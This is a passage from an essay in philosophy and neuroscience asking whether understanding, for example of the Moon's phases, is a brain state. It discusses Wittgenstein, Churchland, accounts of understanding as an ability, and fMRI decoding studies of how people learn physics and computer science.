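That was a fair answer in 1953. Researchers can now watch an artificial network learn to read aloud, as NETtalk did. Its training changed the weights a little at a time, so no reading connection appeared at any one moment. This supports Wittgenstein's point about the first word. But the weights are also a real mechanism that produces the right sounds, and changing them enough would ruin the reading.

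Another way to resist him is to compare understanding to measles, though the comparison is hard to accept. Doctors could identify measles only by its symptoms until virologists isolated the virus in the 1950s. Now a child who has the rash but not the virus doesn't have measles, however typical she looks. Similarly, neuroscientists might one day find the pattern behind understanding, and we would then use it to judge who understands, whatever people say and do. But suppose a scanner showed that one pupil lacked a pattern that everyone else had, yet he continued every series correctly, explained each step and caught the teacher's mistakes. We would conclude that he understood in an unusual way. This counts against identifying understanding with any particular pattern, but not against the view that brain activity realises it, since something in his brain must still enable him to continue the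 series.

The philosopher Saul Kripke developed a harder version of the problem in 1982. From a complete record of a pupil's weights, we might work out what he will write after 1000, but not what he ought to write. If an ordinary pupil writes 1004 once because he is tired, his brain produced that answer just as it produced the right ones. To call it a slip, the teacher needs a standard that isn't a fact about what the pupil's brain will do. Kripke reads Wittgenstein as finding this standard in the agreement of a community, though most commentators doubt that Wittgenstein held this view.

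The standard is easier to find for explanatory understanding. If the Moon shone by its own light, how it looked would depend on the Moon and on how light travels, not on what a community would agree to say. This means that part of what makes the student's state count as understanding lies outside her head.

### Understanding as an ability

Wittgenstein noticed that "understands" works much like "can". Alison Hills developed a similar thought in "Understanding Why" (2016), where she argues that someone who understands why a thing is so has the relation between the thing and its reason under her control. She lists six abilities. A student who understands the phases of the Moon should be able to:

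1. follow somebody else's explanation of them;
2. explain them in her own words;
3. work out that there will be phases from the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as Venus;
5. give the right reason when someone tells her that the Moon has phases;
6. give the right reason in the similar case.

A student who has only memorised the textbook sentence can do the fifth, and may seem able to do the second until her teacher asks her to use different words.

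In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding something means having a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. The manipulations must be mental, because he regards understanding as a mental phenomenon. The student, for example, might imagine turning a ball in lamplight. Wilkenfeld intends his account to cover understanding people and works of art as well as events, so it is less specific than Hills's list about what is special about grasping a reason.

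An ability, like the sleeping astronomer's understanding, can't be a momentary activation pattern. Wittgenstein asks whether you know how to play chess all the time or only while you are making a move, and if only then, whether you know the whole of chess during each move. A pain can stop over lunch and come back in the afternoon, but it would be strange to ask whether someone's understanding of a word had done the same. He also asks whether a cylinder fits into a hollow one only while it is inside. It still fits when the two are side by side on a bench.

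The cylinders suggest how a brain could have an ability without containing anything mysterious. A solid cylinder 20 mm wide fits inside a hollow one with an inner width of 21 mm, and the fit isn't something additional to the two widths. Similarly, the answers the student would give follow from her weights, together with how her neurons are connected and how they respond to signals. Churchland could therefore identify understanding with a trained network's readiness to produce the right patterns, and treat activation as what happens when the student uses that understanding. This is a large change from calling explanatory understanding an activated prototype vector, but it isn't arbitrary, because he already located knowledge in the weights. The ability argument defeats the original identity claim but not the claim that the brain realises understanding, provided that the weights are part of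 what realises it.

Weights aren't quite enough for an ability either, since the student can't answer questions under anaesthetic or in a language she doesn't speak. Wittgenstein points out that we sometimes say "I can walk, as far as the state of my legs is concerned". On the revised account, we could similarly say that the student can answer, as far as the state of her brain is concerned.

Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, thinks that practical understanding consists of skills, which people learn and partly control, and that a person must be responsible for having them. If a bolt of lightning gave a man's brain exactly the same weights as an astronomer's, he could answer any question that she can, but he would have done nothing to acquire the skill. If Stuart's condition applied to explanatory understanding, the man would not understand, and inspecting his present weights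 could not show why. But his lack of responsibility for the skill seems a better reason for not praising him than for denying that he understands.

### Two students and two moons

Other objections concern truth. Khalifa and colleagues hold that understanding why something is so requires having a correct explanation of it, a principle they call the Explanatory Floor. Someone who has no correct explanation of why apples fall, for example, doesn't understand why they fall. This principle causes serious trouble for the identity claim.

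Suppose a planet is exactly like Earth except that its moon is a black globe that absorbs all sunlight. Long ago, engineers covered the globe with lights and programmed them to imitate the phases of a sunlit moon. Nobody alive knows this. A teacher on that planet darkens a room, switches on a lamp and gives a student a ball to hold. By coincidence, the student's brain ends up with the same weights and activation pattern as the brain of the student on Earth, and both girls would give the same answers to every question. But the student on Earth understands why her Moon has phases, while the other student has been taught a false explanation of her moon's phases.

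If that description is right, the difference between them can't be in their brains. Including the weights along with the activation doesn't help, because the weights are the same too. Hilary Putnam used a similar pair of planets in 1975 to argue that the meanings of words are not in the head.

Churchland's looser standard, that the correct prototype is the best one currently available, doesn't clearly save the identity claim. If he meant the best available to anybody, two people with identical brains could still differ in whether they understand, because one might live in a century with better theories. If he meant the best available to the person herself, her brain might determine whether she understands. But then the student on Earth already had the correct prototype when she blamed the Earth's shadow, as long as she hadn't thought of a better one.

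Luck may cause a further problem. Suppose a classmate invents an explanation of the phases to impress the student, and by chance it is right. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used them in 1963 to show that a justified true belief may not be knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that they can undermine understanding too. If so, a student could have the right brain state and the right explanation and still not understand, because her source was unreliable. Jonathan Kvanvig disagrees, arguing that luck doesn't matter once somebody grasps how the facts fit together. He seems right if the student checks the explanation with a lamp and a ball, but the case is less clear if she takes it on trust.

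### False theories that help people understand

Perhaps understanding doesn't require truth. Catherine Elgin has argued that scientists understand a great deal through what she calls felicitous falsehoods. The ideal gas law is a standard example. For one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules), the law is:

pressure = R × temperature ÷ volume

where R is a constant. The usual derivation treats the molecules as points that don't attract each other, which is false of every real gas. The van der Waals equation allows for the molecules' size and attraction. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, about 27°C, in a 25-litre container, the ideal law gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 0.981. In a one-litre container, the figures are 24.6 and 22.1. The false assumptions do almost no harm in the first container and a good deal more in the second.

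Elgin also points to the history of science. Copernicus wrongly thought that the planets moved in circles, but he surely understood their motions better than Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre. That would be hard to say if understanding strictly required truth.

Those who think understanding requires truth can reply that an idealisation helps because of what is true in it. Moving molecules do cause the pressure, and on Michael Strevens's view, the false assumption that they don't attract each other indicates that attraction makes hardly any difference. Khalifa and colleagues mention another option, requiring only that an explanation be acceptable by the best available methods and evidence. On that option, the student with the artificial moon might understand until a better telescope on her planet provides evidence against her explanation.

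*Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (2023) goes further and rejects any requirement of accuracy. On its account, understanding is the ability to manipulate a representation in ways that satisfy the interests that matter in the context. If all that matters is predicting tomorrow's phase, both students understand equally well. But if people on their planets are planning expeditions, the second student will be badly wrong about what the astronauts will find.

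None of this makes understanding a state inside the head. Elgin requires a falsehood to be true enough for the purpose, and whether it is depends on the gas and the size of the container as well as on the person. The explanation about sunlight isn't true enough of a moon made of lamps. Even on the view that drops accuracy altogether, success depends on how the representation performs in the world and on what somebody wants from it.

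Churchland would do better to give up the claim that understanding as a whole is a brain state, and say only that its inner component, which the two students share, consists in weights and activations. Donald Davidson's comparison of mental states with sunburn illustrates the difference. Sunburn is a condition of the skin, but red skin counts as sunburn only if the Sun caused it. An identical burn from a lamp isn't sunburn. Sunburn still has a lot to do with skin, though, and a dermatologist can explain the redness and peeling without knowing where the light came from.

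*Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld, 2017) makes this division look natural by treating accuracy and the abilities that a representation gives a person as two separate ways in which understanding can be good. The two students would score the same on ability but differently on accuracy.

One drawback of this division is that a person who thoroughly misunderstands something may have the same inner component as a person who understands it. The theory then becomes an account of making sense of things, rightly or wrongly. The realisation claim also needs a small change, because the brain's state produces understanding only when it fits the facts. If understanding requires even approximate truth, the identity claim is false.

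### The feeling of understanding

Wittgenstein describes a man who has been trying to remember a tune. The man suddenly says "Now I know it", begins to sing, and gets stuck, though he may have been completely certain. People have the same experience when they try to explain something. The feeling of understanding, more than the ability to explain, seems to arrive at a particular moment.

J. D. Trout argued in "Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding" (2002) that this feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. He blamed two well-known biases. People are generally overconfident about what they know, and once they learn how something turned out, they think they could have predicted it. A bad explanation can therefore feel as satisfying as a good one. The student probably felt that she understood the phases when she blamed the Earth's shadow. Grimm (2006) adds that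 understanding isn't transparent to the person who has it, so people can think they understand when they don't.

The philosopher Henk de Regt agreed with Trout about the feeling but thought he had rejected too much along with it. Scientists need theories they can use, and whether they can use one depends on their skills as well as on the theory. De Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. A physicist who pictures a gas as a crowd of flying molecules can see at once that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. It doesn't matter whether this gives her a pleasant feeling. De Regt's answer seems right, but it makes understanding an ability, so it supports the view that understanding lies in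 the weights rather than in the sudden moment of insight that Churchland's model explained so well.

Khalifa and colleagues report that some developmental psychologists think this unreliable feeling evolved as an immediate reward for gaining abilities that help us survive. Sweetness is a similar reward. It usually comes from sugar but can also come from a sweetener with no calories. Khalifa and colleagues also describe experiments in which people who tried to explain data with no real pattern put things in the wrong categories and made worse predictions.

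### How does a zip work?

In "The misunderstood limits of folk science" (2002), a series of twelve studies, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how far the feeling of understanding can differ from the ability to explain. In the first study, sixteen graduate students at Yale learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow and deep knowledge of a crossbow. They then rated how well they understood 48 things. Next, the researchers asked them to explain in detail, step by step, how a few devices worked, such as a zip, a flush toilet, a cylinder lock and a helicopter. The students rated their understanding again, and once more after answering a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated both what they had known at the beginning and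 what they knew now.

Their ratings fell when they tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it again with 33 Yale undergraduates and with 24 undergraduates at a less selective university. The last rating rose once the students had read the expert's explanation, so they hadn't simply lost confidence in everything. The illusion was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, procedures such as how to bake biscuits, and the plots of films. People can apparently judge whether they can retell a film more accurately than whether they can explain a lock.

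Later studies have mostly confirmed the drop in ratings. Candice Mills and Keil found it in schoolchildren in 2004. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people also became less confident that they understood political policies, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, after trying to explain how the policies would work. They reported that this made people's political opinions more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated those experiments with more than a thousand people in all. Their participants again lowered their ratings of their understanding, but their opinions became no more moderate, which leaves the political effect in doubt.

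These results matter for any attempt to find understanding in the brain. If a researcher asked people to press a button when they understood something, the button presses would record when people felt they understood. An activation pattern that matched the presses perfectly might be the pattern for feeling satisfied with an explanation, and a person can feel satisfied with an explanation of a lock while having no idea how the lock works.

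Rozenblit and Keil also found that the illusion was strongest for devices with a high proportion of visible parts. They suggested that people may mistake what they can work out with a device in front of them for something they carry in their heads. With a zip, for example, people can work out much of how it operates by moving the slider and looking at the teeth.

### Coins on a board

That would be less of a mistake if some understanding really did depend on things outside the head. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski defend this possibility in "External representations and scientific understanding" (2015). They hold that understanding a phenomenon means being able to answer what-if questions about it correctly, and that scientists often answer such questions by manipulating models, diagrams and computer simulations. Bechtel had made a similar point about diagrams and sentences when discussing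 where theories are located. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski apply it to understanding itself.

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows how much understanding can depend on something outside the head. He put two kinds of coin on a board of squares to represent two groups of people in a city. If fewer than, say, a third of a coin's neighbours were of its own kind, he moved it to an empty square where at least a third were. After enough moves, the coins usually end up in large separate blocks, although the rule doesn't require any coin to be in a majority. Hardly anybody can work out in their head what would happen if the threshold were half instead, or if a quarter of the squares were empty, but anyone patient enough can find out by using the board.

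If a researcher can answer these questions only with the board, does she understand segregation? A critic could say that the board just helps her to understand, as her glasses do, and that the understanding is in her brain. This is plausible for results she has learned well enough to remember, but less plausible for a simulation with thousands of interacting parts, whose results she could never work out unaided. Still, the board, like the diagram of the heart, is no use to someone who can't read it. Wittgenstein, discussing how somebody applies a picture of a cube, remarked that it makes no difference whether the picture is in the person's imagination or is a drawing or model in front of them.

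If Kuorikoski and Ylikoski are right, two researchers with identical brains could differ in understanding because only one of them has a board and coins, which would be another reason to reject the identity claim. The realisation claim would survive in a weaker form, with understanding depending partly on activation patterns and partly on the coins. Ylikoski also warned in 2009 that scientists suffer from the illusion of depth. A researcher who has watched a simulation run many times may feel that she understands the city when she is only familiar with the pictures.

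### Can experiments decide between these theories?

Most of the arguments so far have relied on what we would say about imaginary people. That method needs care because, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, philosophers have often had long training in formal logic, so their sense of how "we" reason may not be typical. They propose that philosophers suggest what kinds of reasoning understanding involves, and that psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists test whether people actually reason in those ways. They think philosophy will remain useful as a source of hypotheses and as a guide to fitting different explanations together, even if a science of understanding develops from it, as other parts of psychology have.

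One of the methods they recommend, control-and-contrast, uses a pair of experiments to compare two explanations. Suppose psychologists want to know whether students answer what-if questions after the lesson with the lamp by imagining a half-lit ball or by repeating a verbal rule to themselves. In the first experiment, the students answer while holding a complicated pattern of dots in mind, which interferes with imagining. In the second, they answer while saying "the, the, the" aloud, which interferes with silent speech. Imagining is the better explanation if they succeed only in the second experiment, and the verbal rule is better if they succeed only in the first. Success in both would not show which explanation is better, and failure in both would suggest that the students need both the image and the rule.

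Experiments could make the ability accounts much more precise. Many psychologists think that people have a fast, intuitive way of reasoning and a slow, effortful one, and can use either on the same problem. One student might then answer a question about Venus immediately, while another takes a minute to work it out. On Hills's list, both students have the same ability. Experiments could test whether the two ways of reasoning fail under the same conditions, and so whether one ability can be realised in two ways, perhaps even in the same person.

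But no experiment on the two students with different moons could show that only one of them understands, because both would press the same buttons at the same speed and have the same brain activity. Researchers would have to examine the moons to find the difference.

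## What do brain recordings show when people understand something?

The lesson with the lamp changed the student's brain as well as her answers, and a scanner might detect the change. Most researchers look for such changes with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow rather than the activity of neurons. When part of the brain is busy, extra oxygen-rich blood flows into it for several seconds, and the scanner detects this increase, as Fitzgerald (2016) explains in *This is your brain on physics*. About every two seconds, the scanner produces a number for each voxel, typically a cube of tissue three millimetres wide. In the cortex, the brain's outer layer, a voxel of that size contains several hundred thousand neurons. The patterns in these studies are therefore far coarser than the ones in Churchland's theory, and two different activation patterns could produce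 the same scan.

To train a decoder, researchers give a computer program some of a person's scans, labelled with what the person was seeing or thinking about. The program learns to tell scans with different labels apart, and the researchers then test it on new scans without labels. According to *Canonical template tracking*, if the decoder does better than chance on the new scans, researchers can learn something about the content of the brain's representations. But a decoder can do better than chance by using any difference between scans with different labels, even the student being more tired after her lesson than before it.

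### Thinking about gravity

In 2016, Robert Mason and Marcel Just published *Neural Representations of Physics Concepts*, a study of nine advanced students of physics and engineering. Each student first listed two or three properties for each of 30 physics terms, such as "vector" and "motion" for velocity. In the scanner, the terms came up several times in random order, and the student thought about each one. For each new scan, a decoder ranked all 30 terms from most to least likely. Its mean rank accuracy was 0.75, where 1 means that the right term always comes first and 0.5 is chance. On average, the right term came about eighth, while guessing would have put it between 15th and 16th. A decoder trained on the other students' scans had an accuracy of 0.71, which put the right term between ninth and tenth. Carnegie Mellon's announcement, Rea's *Scientists Discover How the Brain Repurposes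 Itself To Learn Scientific Concepts* (2016), somewhat overstates these results by saying that the researchers could identify which concept a student was thinking about.

Mason and Just also found five factors that accounted for much of the variation between the patterns. One was the length of the word. They interpreted the other four as causal motion, periodicity, algebraic form, and the flow of energy. Causal motion was strong for gravity and torque, and periodicity was strong for sound waves. Rea adds that the brain systems that process the rhythm of a galloping horse also help people understand waves. This closely resembles Churchland's conceptual redeployment, as when Huygens used what he knew about sound to think about light.

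However, all nine students already knew the terms, so the study measured thinking about familiar concepts. They didn't have to explain anything, and the researchers didn't compare them with people who misunderstood torque.

In *The neuroscience of advanced scientific concepts* (2021), Mason, Schumacher and Just scanned ten physics professors as they thought about 45 concepts, including some far from everyday life, such as dark matter. Six other physicists rated each concept on four dimensions, such as how measurable it is. The researchers used 44 of the concepts to work out how the ratings related to activity in 30 places in the brain, then predicted the pattern for the remaining concept from its ratings alone. On average, the predictions accounted for 82% of the variation in activity across the 30 places. But when a program ranked the 45 concepts by how closely their predicted patterns matched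 an observed one, the right concept came only about 14th, so the patterns for different concepts must have been rather alike.

This is the kind of evidence McCauley wanted for an identity claim, because similarities in meaning correspond to similarities between patterns of activation. But it is evidence about concepts, and a person can know that gravity is measurable without understanding why things fall.

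### Who knows more?

*Decoding individual differences in STEM learning from functional MRI data* (Cetron, Connolly and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 engineering students with 14 students who had taken no physics or engineering at university. Everyone saw photographs of 24 structures, such as bridges and lampposts, with one part outlined in red. They had six seconds to consider which forces must be acting on that part to keep it still. Then they saw the picture again with arrows for the forces and had to say whether the arrows were right.

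The structures belonged to three types, which engineers distinguish by how they carry loads: cantilevers (beams fixed at only one end), trusses and vertical loads. Nobody mentioned these types to the students, and each structure looked like at least one structure of a different type. For each person, the researchers searched for the network of brain regions whose patterns best separated the three types in the six seconds before the arrows appeared. A decoder using that network identified the type correctly 77.4% of the time for engineering students and 70.2% of the time for novices. Choosing each person's best network probably made both figures too high, so the difference between the groups matters more than either figure. Each person's score also predicted how well they did on the arrows and on two written tests of mechanics. Two simpler scores, one based only on the overall level of activity,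 didn't predict these results.

Cetron and colleagues linked a brain pattern to correct answers, and the hidden types make it unlikely that the students' brains were only registering what the structures looked like. In the first round, the engineering students judged 75.0% of the arrows correctly and the novices 53.6%, barely better than guessing. By the fourth round the novices had reached 76.5%, although nobody had told them which answers were right. The researchers based their score on the first round alone, so that it would reflect what people knew beforehand. It would be interesting to know whether the novices' brain patterns separated the three types any better as they caught up. If not, the novices must have found another way to get the answers.

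Engineering students also differ from novices in ways other than understanding. They have spent longer looking at bridges and probably find them more interesting. The same problem affects a later paper, Cetron, Connolly and colleagues' *Using the force* (2020), which reports that the engineering students' patterns resembled one another and differed from the novices'.

One way to avoid the problem is to follow the same people as they learn. Meshulam, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2021), in *Neural alignment predicts learning outcomes in students*, scanned 20 Princeton students six times during an introductory computer science course. All 20 had scored zero on the final exam when they took it at the start. They watched just over three hours of lecture videos during the first five scans and retook the exam during the last. For every 30 seconds of video, the researchers compared the pattern in each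 student's brain with the average pattern of the rest of the class. Students whose patterns were closer to the average got better marks, with a correlation of 0.75 in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory.

That is a strong correlation, but attention could explain it, as Meshulam and colleagues acknowledge. A student who daydreams won't respond to the video as the others do and probably won't do well in the exam. The correlation was also 0.46 in the part of the cortex that first receives sound and 0.41 in the part that first receives signals from the eyes, where nobody would expect to find an understanding of algorithms.

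### Giving an explanation in the scanner

The exam provides better evidence about understanding. Students answered 16 questions aloud in their own words, taking about half a minute on each. Explaining something in your own words is one of the abilities on Hills's list. Two teaching assistants marked every answer from 0 to 3. Meshulam and colleagues compared each student's brain pattern during a question with the average pattern of a few experts on the same question, and checked whether the match was closer on the questions she answered better. Because this compares each student's answers only with her own other answers, general diligence or a good memory can't explain the result.

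Her better answers did tend to go with closer matches, but the relationship was weak. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain near its midline, the correlation between marks and similarity to the experts was 0.23 on average. For similarity to the class it was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in marks. In the hippocampus, which had given the best predictions during the lectures, similarity to the experts had no detectable connection with marks. The researchers ruled out the length of the answers as an explanation. But people who answer a question correctly use many of the same words, and saying those words could account for some of the similarity in their brain activity.

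They also tried something closer to Churchland's idea of a map. They measured how similar a student's pattern for each question was to the class's patterns for the other 15, which gives the question a position among the others. Students tended to get better marks on questions whose positions matched those in the class's map. But when the researchers used the experts' map instead, they found no significant relation to marks anywhere in the brain.

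Meshulam and colleagues had complete data from only four experts, so the test may have been too weak to detect a relation. They also suggest that experts may organise the course material differently because they know how it fits into the whole field. If so, students can give good explanations without organising the material as experts do. That would be a problem for Churchland's later view, on which a theory is a map in activation space and people share a theory by sharing the map.

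### Reading and hearing explanations

Keller, Mason and colleagues (2024), in *The neural and cognitive basis of expository text comprehension*, scanned 31 people as they read 16 technical passages three times each. The readers then took a multiple-choice test. Activity in four brain regions accounted for 76% of the variation in their scores. When the researchers fitted their model to two of the readings and tested it on the third, it still accounted for nearly half of the variation. But all three readings came from the same 31 people, so this doesn't show how well the model would work for anyone else. Readers could also have answered some questions correctly by remembering a phrase from the passage without understanding it.

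More brain activity doesn't always mean more understanding. *Causal inference*, a review, describes an experiment in which people read sentences that had a close causal connection, a looser one or none. Several regions were most active for the loosely connected sentences, which also took longest to read. The extra activity probably came from finding the connection. People presumably understood the closely connected sentences at least as well, with less work.

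It is also doubtful that one part of the brain responds whenever somebody grasps a cause. *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* (2025) reports a search for such a region in people reading pairs of sentences, some of which led them to infer a cause. No region responded more to the causal pairs across all the topics. Brain scans may therefore show little in common between a parent who understands how a virus causes a rash and an engineer who understands why a bridge stays up.

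Other researchers record teachers and learners at the same time, usually with electrodes on the scalp or near-infrared light, which measures blood oxygen near the brain's surface. *Learning from others is good, with others is better* describes a study by Davidesco and colleagues of a science class with one teacher and four students. The students were more likely to remember information a week later if the brain rhythms of the people in the room had been in step when they heard it. These rhythms are a well-known sign of attention, so the synchrony may have marked the moments when people were listening. *The Teaching Brain* describes another experiment, in which Pan and colleagues found that the link between learning and synchrony came from the teacher's guiding questions and hints, not from definitions or clarifications. However, *Learning with others* (2025), a study of 27 unscripted lessons,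 found that while learners were taking in new information, less synchrony in some regions went with better learning.

### Insight

Brain recordings are most likely to support Churchland on sudden recognition, which his model explains best. Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025), in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, showed 31 people 120 Mooney images, stark black-and-white pictures of things like dogs and doorknobs that look like meaningless blots at first. People had ten seconds to find the object and pressed a button when they did. They then rated how sudden the solution was, how positive they felt and how certain they were, and chose a category for the object. The researchers added the three ratings to get a score for insight. Five days later, they tested people's memory of the pictures.

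In two regions involved in recognising objects, the pattern of activity changed between the picture's appearance and the button press, and it changed more when the insight was stronger. The new pattern also matched the object's meaning better, which the researchers measured by comparing the geometry of people's brain patterns with that of two artificial networks, one trained on images and the other on text. These effects were small but consistent. The odds that someone remembered the object five days later were about twice as high after a strong insight as after a weak one.

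These results fit the idea that an incomplete input can suddenly activate a learned pattern. But people were recognizing things, and the insight score measured a feeling that came with their answers. They also reported strong insight for 40.5% of their wrong answers, so the feeling often occurred without correct recognition. Becker and colleagues left the wrong answers out of their brain analyses, so we can't tell from their results whether a false insight looks any different in the brain from a real one. The student may have had a false insight when she first thought of the Earth's shadow.

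Activity also rose with insight in the hippocampus and in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Most of the effect that the researchers could attribute to one of the ratings came from certainty. A scan of the student as she said "I see!" could therefore reveal a lot about how sure she was.

### From an active region to a mental process

Keller and colleagues found that people who understood the technical passages poorly had more activity in certain regions near the brain's midline. People also use those regions to remember their own experiences, so the researchers inferred that poor readers were drawing on such memories. This is a reverse inference, which goes from brain activity to a mental process. Researchers ordinarily go from a task to brain activity, as when they show people frightened faces and find that the amygdala becomes active. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared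 spectroscopy studies* (2025) explains that an active amygdala doesn't show that somebody is afraid, because learning, surprise and attention activate it too.

The strength of a reverse inference depends on how many other things activate the region. Suppose that 40 out of 200 tasks involve remembering your own past, and that a region is active in 32 of those 40. If it is also active in 80 of the other 160 tasks, then 112 tasks activate it, and 29% of them involve such memories. That is only 9 percentage points above the 20% we would have guessed without a scanner. If it is active in only 8 of the other tasks, then 40 tasks activate it, and 80% of them involve such memories.

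Early experiments showed that the anterior cingulate cortex responds to conflict between mental processes. Many researchers then made a bad reverse inference and took activity there as a sign of conflict. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, later work showed that mental and physical effort activate it even without conflict. When Meshulam's students answered well, their brain activity most resembled the experts' in this same region. We can't tell from the location alone whether the students and experts shared an understanding, a kind of effort or something else.

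Some reverse inferences are valid, as the 80% case shows, although the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack's criticisms persuaded some researchers that none are. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* recommends combining many experiments, so that researchers can take into account all the tasks that activate a region. Keller and colleagues used such a database, Neurosynth, to link regions with processes. But these databases only cover processes that researchers have already studied in a scanner, and few studies have scanned people as they grasp an explanation.

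Mason and Just's claim about the galloping horse is also a reverse inference. It would be stronger if they had also scanned the same students listening to hoofbeats, and a decoder trained on those scans had picked out the wave-related terms.

### From what a decoder finds to what the brain uses

A decoder works with whole patterns, so it can avoid some of the problems with single regions, but it can lead researchers into another mistake. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that what they call the decoder's dictum is false. This is the principle that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence that those patterns represent it.

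Decoding information from neural activity doesn't establish that the activity represents that information. For example, a decoder with access to the signals in a person's retina could tell a half Moon from a full one, even if the person had never heard of the Moon. The information must be in the retina, or nobody could see the difference, but it doesn't follow that the retina represents the phases of the Moon, let alone that the person understands them.

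A decoder can use almost any difference in brain activity, as the word-length factor in Mason and Just's study illustrates. "Heat transfer" is longer than "force", so a decoder could distinguish the two from the brain's response to the printed words, without picking up any thought about physics. Mason and Just could identify that factor, but in the professors' scans, Mason and colleagues found another that physicists were unable to interpret.

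Even if a decoder finds information about physics in a person's brain activity, that information may play no part in what the person goes on to say. A decoder can combine signals from voxels at opposite ends of the brain, but there may be no neurons that receive that combination. In *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms*, Vilarroya (2013) lists four assumptions that researchers have to defend before they can claim to read minds, including that the pattern a decoder identifies corresponds to a representation.

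The brain is more likely to be using the information in a pattern if the pattern also predicts behaviour. In Meshulam's study, a student's pattern for a question was weakly correlated with her mark on that question. But the pattern could still be a by-product. For example, she might feel more confident when she knows the answer, and confident people's brains might show similar activity.

### What would favour identity over correlation?

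Suppose researchers want to test whether understanding the phases of the Moon is a particular brain pattern. They first need people in whom understanding comes apart from what usually accompanies it:

| Student | Gives the right sentence | Feels sure | Can explain the phases of Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with the lamp | yes | yes | yes |
| Memorised the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| Believes the shadow theory | no | yes | no |
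| Worked it out but has doubts | yes | no | yes |

A pattern that only the first and last students have can't be the pattern for knowing the right words, because the second student knows them too. It can't be the pattern for feeling sure either. Most studies so far have compared only people who know more with people who know less. *Brain activity links performance in science reasoning with conceptual approach* describes a more suitable test, which researchers gave to 107 physics students while scanning their brains. Each wrong answer matched a common confusion, so the researchers could tell from the students' mistakes what they believed as well as how much they knew.

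The pattern should also transfer to new problems. A decoder trained on scans of people answering questions about the Moon should identify, without more training, the people who can explain the phases of Venus. If it failed, it might have learned only what people's brains do when they think about the Moon. The decoder should work on new people, and with different words and pictures. *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain* concerns a simpler case of the same idea, patterns that represent how heavy an object is regardless of what it is doing.

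The researchers would then have to intervene, because, as Keller and colleagues say of their own results, fMRI can't establish a direct causal link from neural activity to performance. They could use a magnetic pulse to disturb a region near the surface of the brain, then do the same to a neighbouring region, and compare which abilities the students lost each time. But each pulse would disturb everything in its region at once, so the researchers would learn little about the particular pattern.

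It would be more impressive to produce the pattern in someone who doesn't understand and find that she can then answer the questions. In 2011, Kazuhisa Shibata, Takeo Watanabe and colleagues did something similar for vision. People in a scanner tried to make a disc on a screen grow, though nobody had told them how. It grew when the activity in their visual cortex came closer to the pattern for stripes at a certain angle. After several days, they were better at recognising stripes at that angle, although they hadn't seen any during the training and didn't know what it was for. But stripes are much simpler than explanations, and days of practice presumably changed the strengths of some connections between neurons. If the same method worked for an explanation, the result would therefore be evidence about connection strengths as well as activations.

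Even a successful intervention would not show whether the pattern is the understanding or just one of several patterns that can realise it. To support identity, the researchers would need to find the same pattern, at whatever level of detail the defender of identity specifies, in people who had learned about the phases in very different ways. A student blind from birth who had learned about the phases by touch, with a ball and a heat lamp, would be an especially good test. If she had the pattern too, identity would be much more plausible.

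## Does describing neural activity tell us how a brain works?

Suppose every student who can explain the phases of Venus shares a pattern of brain activity that nobody else has. Researchers could then tell from a scan who understands. They might still not know how a student's brain gets from a question about Venus to the right answer, just as you can recognise a car by the sound of its engine without knowing how the engine works.

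### Three questions about a till

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that anyone studying a system that processes information has to answer three questions about it. One of his examples was a cash register. Suppose it adds 27 and 15.

At the computational level, we ask what the till does and why. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because a fair bill shouldn't depend on the order in which you buy things, and buying nothing should cost nothing.

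At the algorithmic level, we ask how the till represents the prices and what steps it takes to add them. It could add 27 and 15 in ordinary digits, starting with 7 and 5, which make 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1. It could also use binary, which has only the digits 0 and 1. In binary, 27 is 11011 and 15 is 1111, and adding them column by column gives 101010, which is 42.

At the implementation level, we ask what physical parts carry out these steps. An old till uses cogs and a modern one uses transistors, which are tiny electrical switches.

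Someone could trace every cog in an old till without realising that it was adding up a bill. Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. Recordings of neural activity mostly concern the implementation level, although researchers hope to infer the algorithm from them. Churchland's prototype-activation model is mainly a theory about the algorithm, since it concerns how brains represent things and use those representations.

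### Can something explain if nobody understands it?

Many philosophers of neuroscience think that explaining what a brain does means describing a mechanism, that is, how the brain's parts and their organised activities produce its behaviour. The standard example, which Thompson discusses in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, is a neuron's electrical spike. The neuron's membrane contains channels that let particular ions through. When the voltage across the membrane rises far enough, sodium channels open. Positively charged sodium ions rush in and raise the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels. The sodium channels soon shut, and potassium ions flow out through other channels and bring the voltage back down. Someone who knows this, and knows that pufferfish poison blocks sodium channels, can work out what the poison will do to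 the neuron. A recording of the voltage would show the spike's shape but wouldn't explain why spikes happen.

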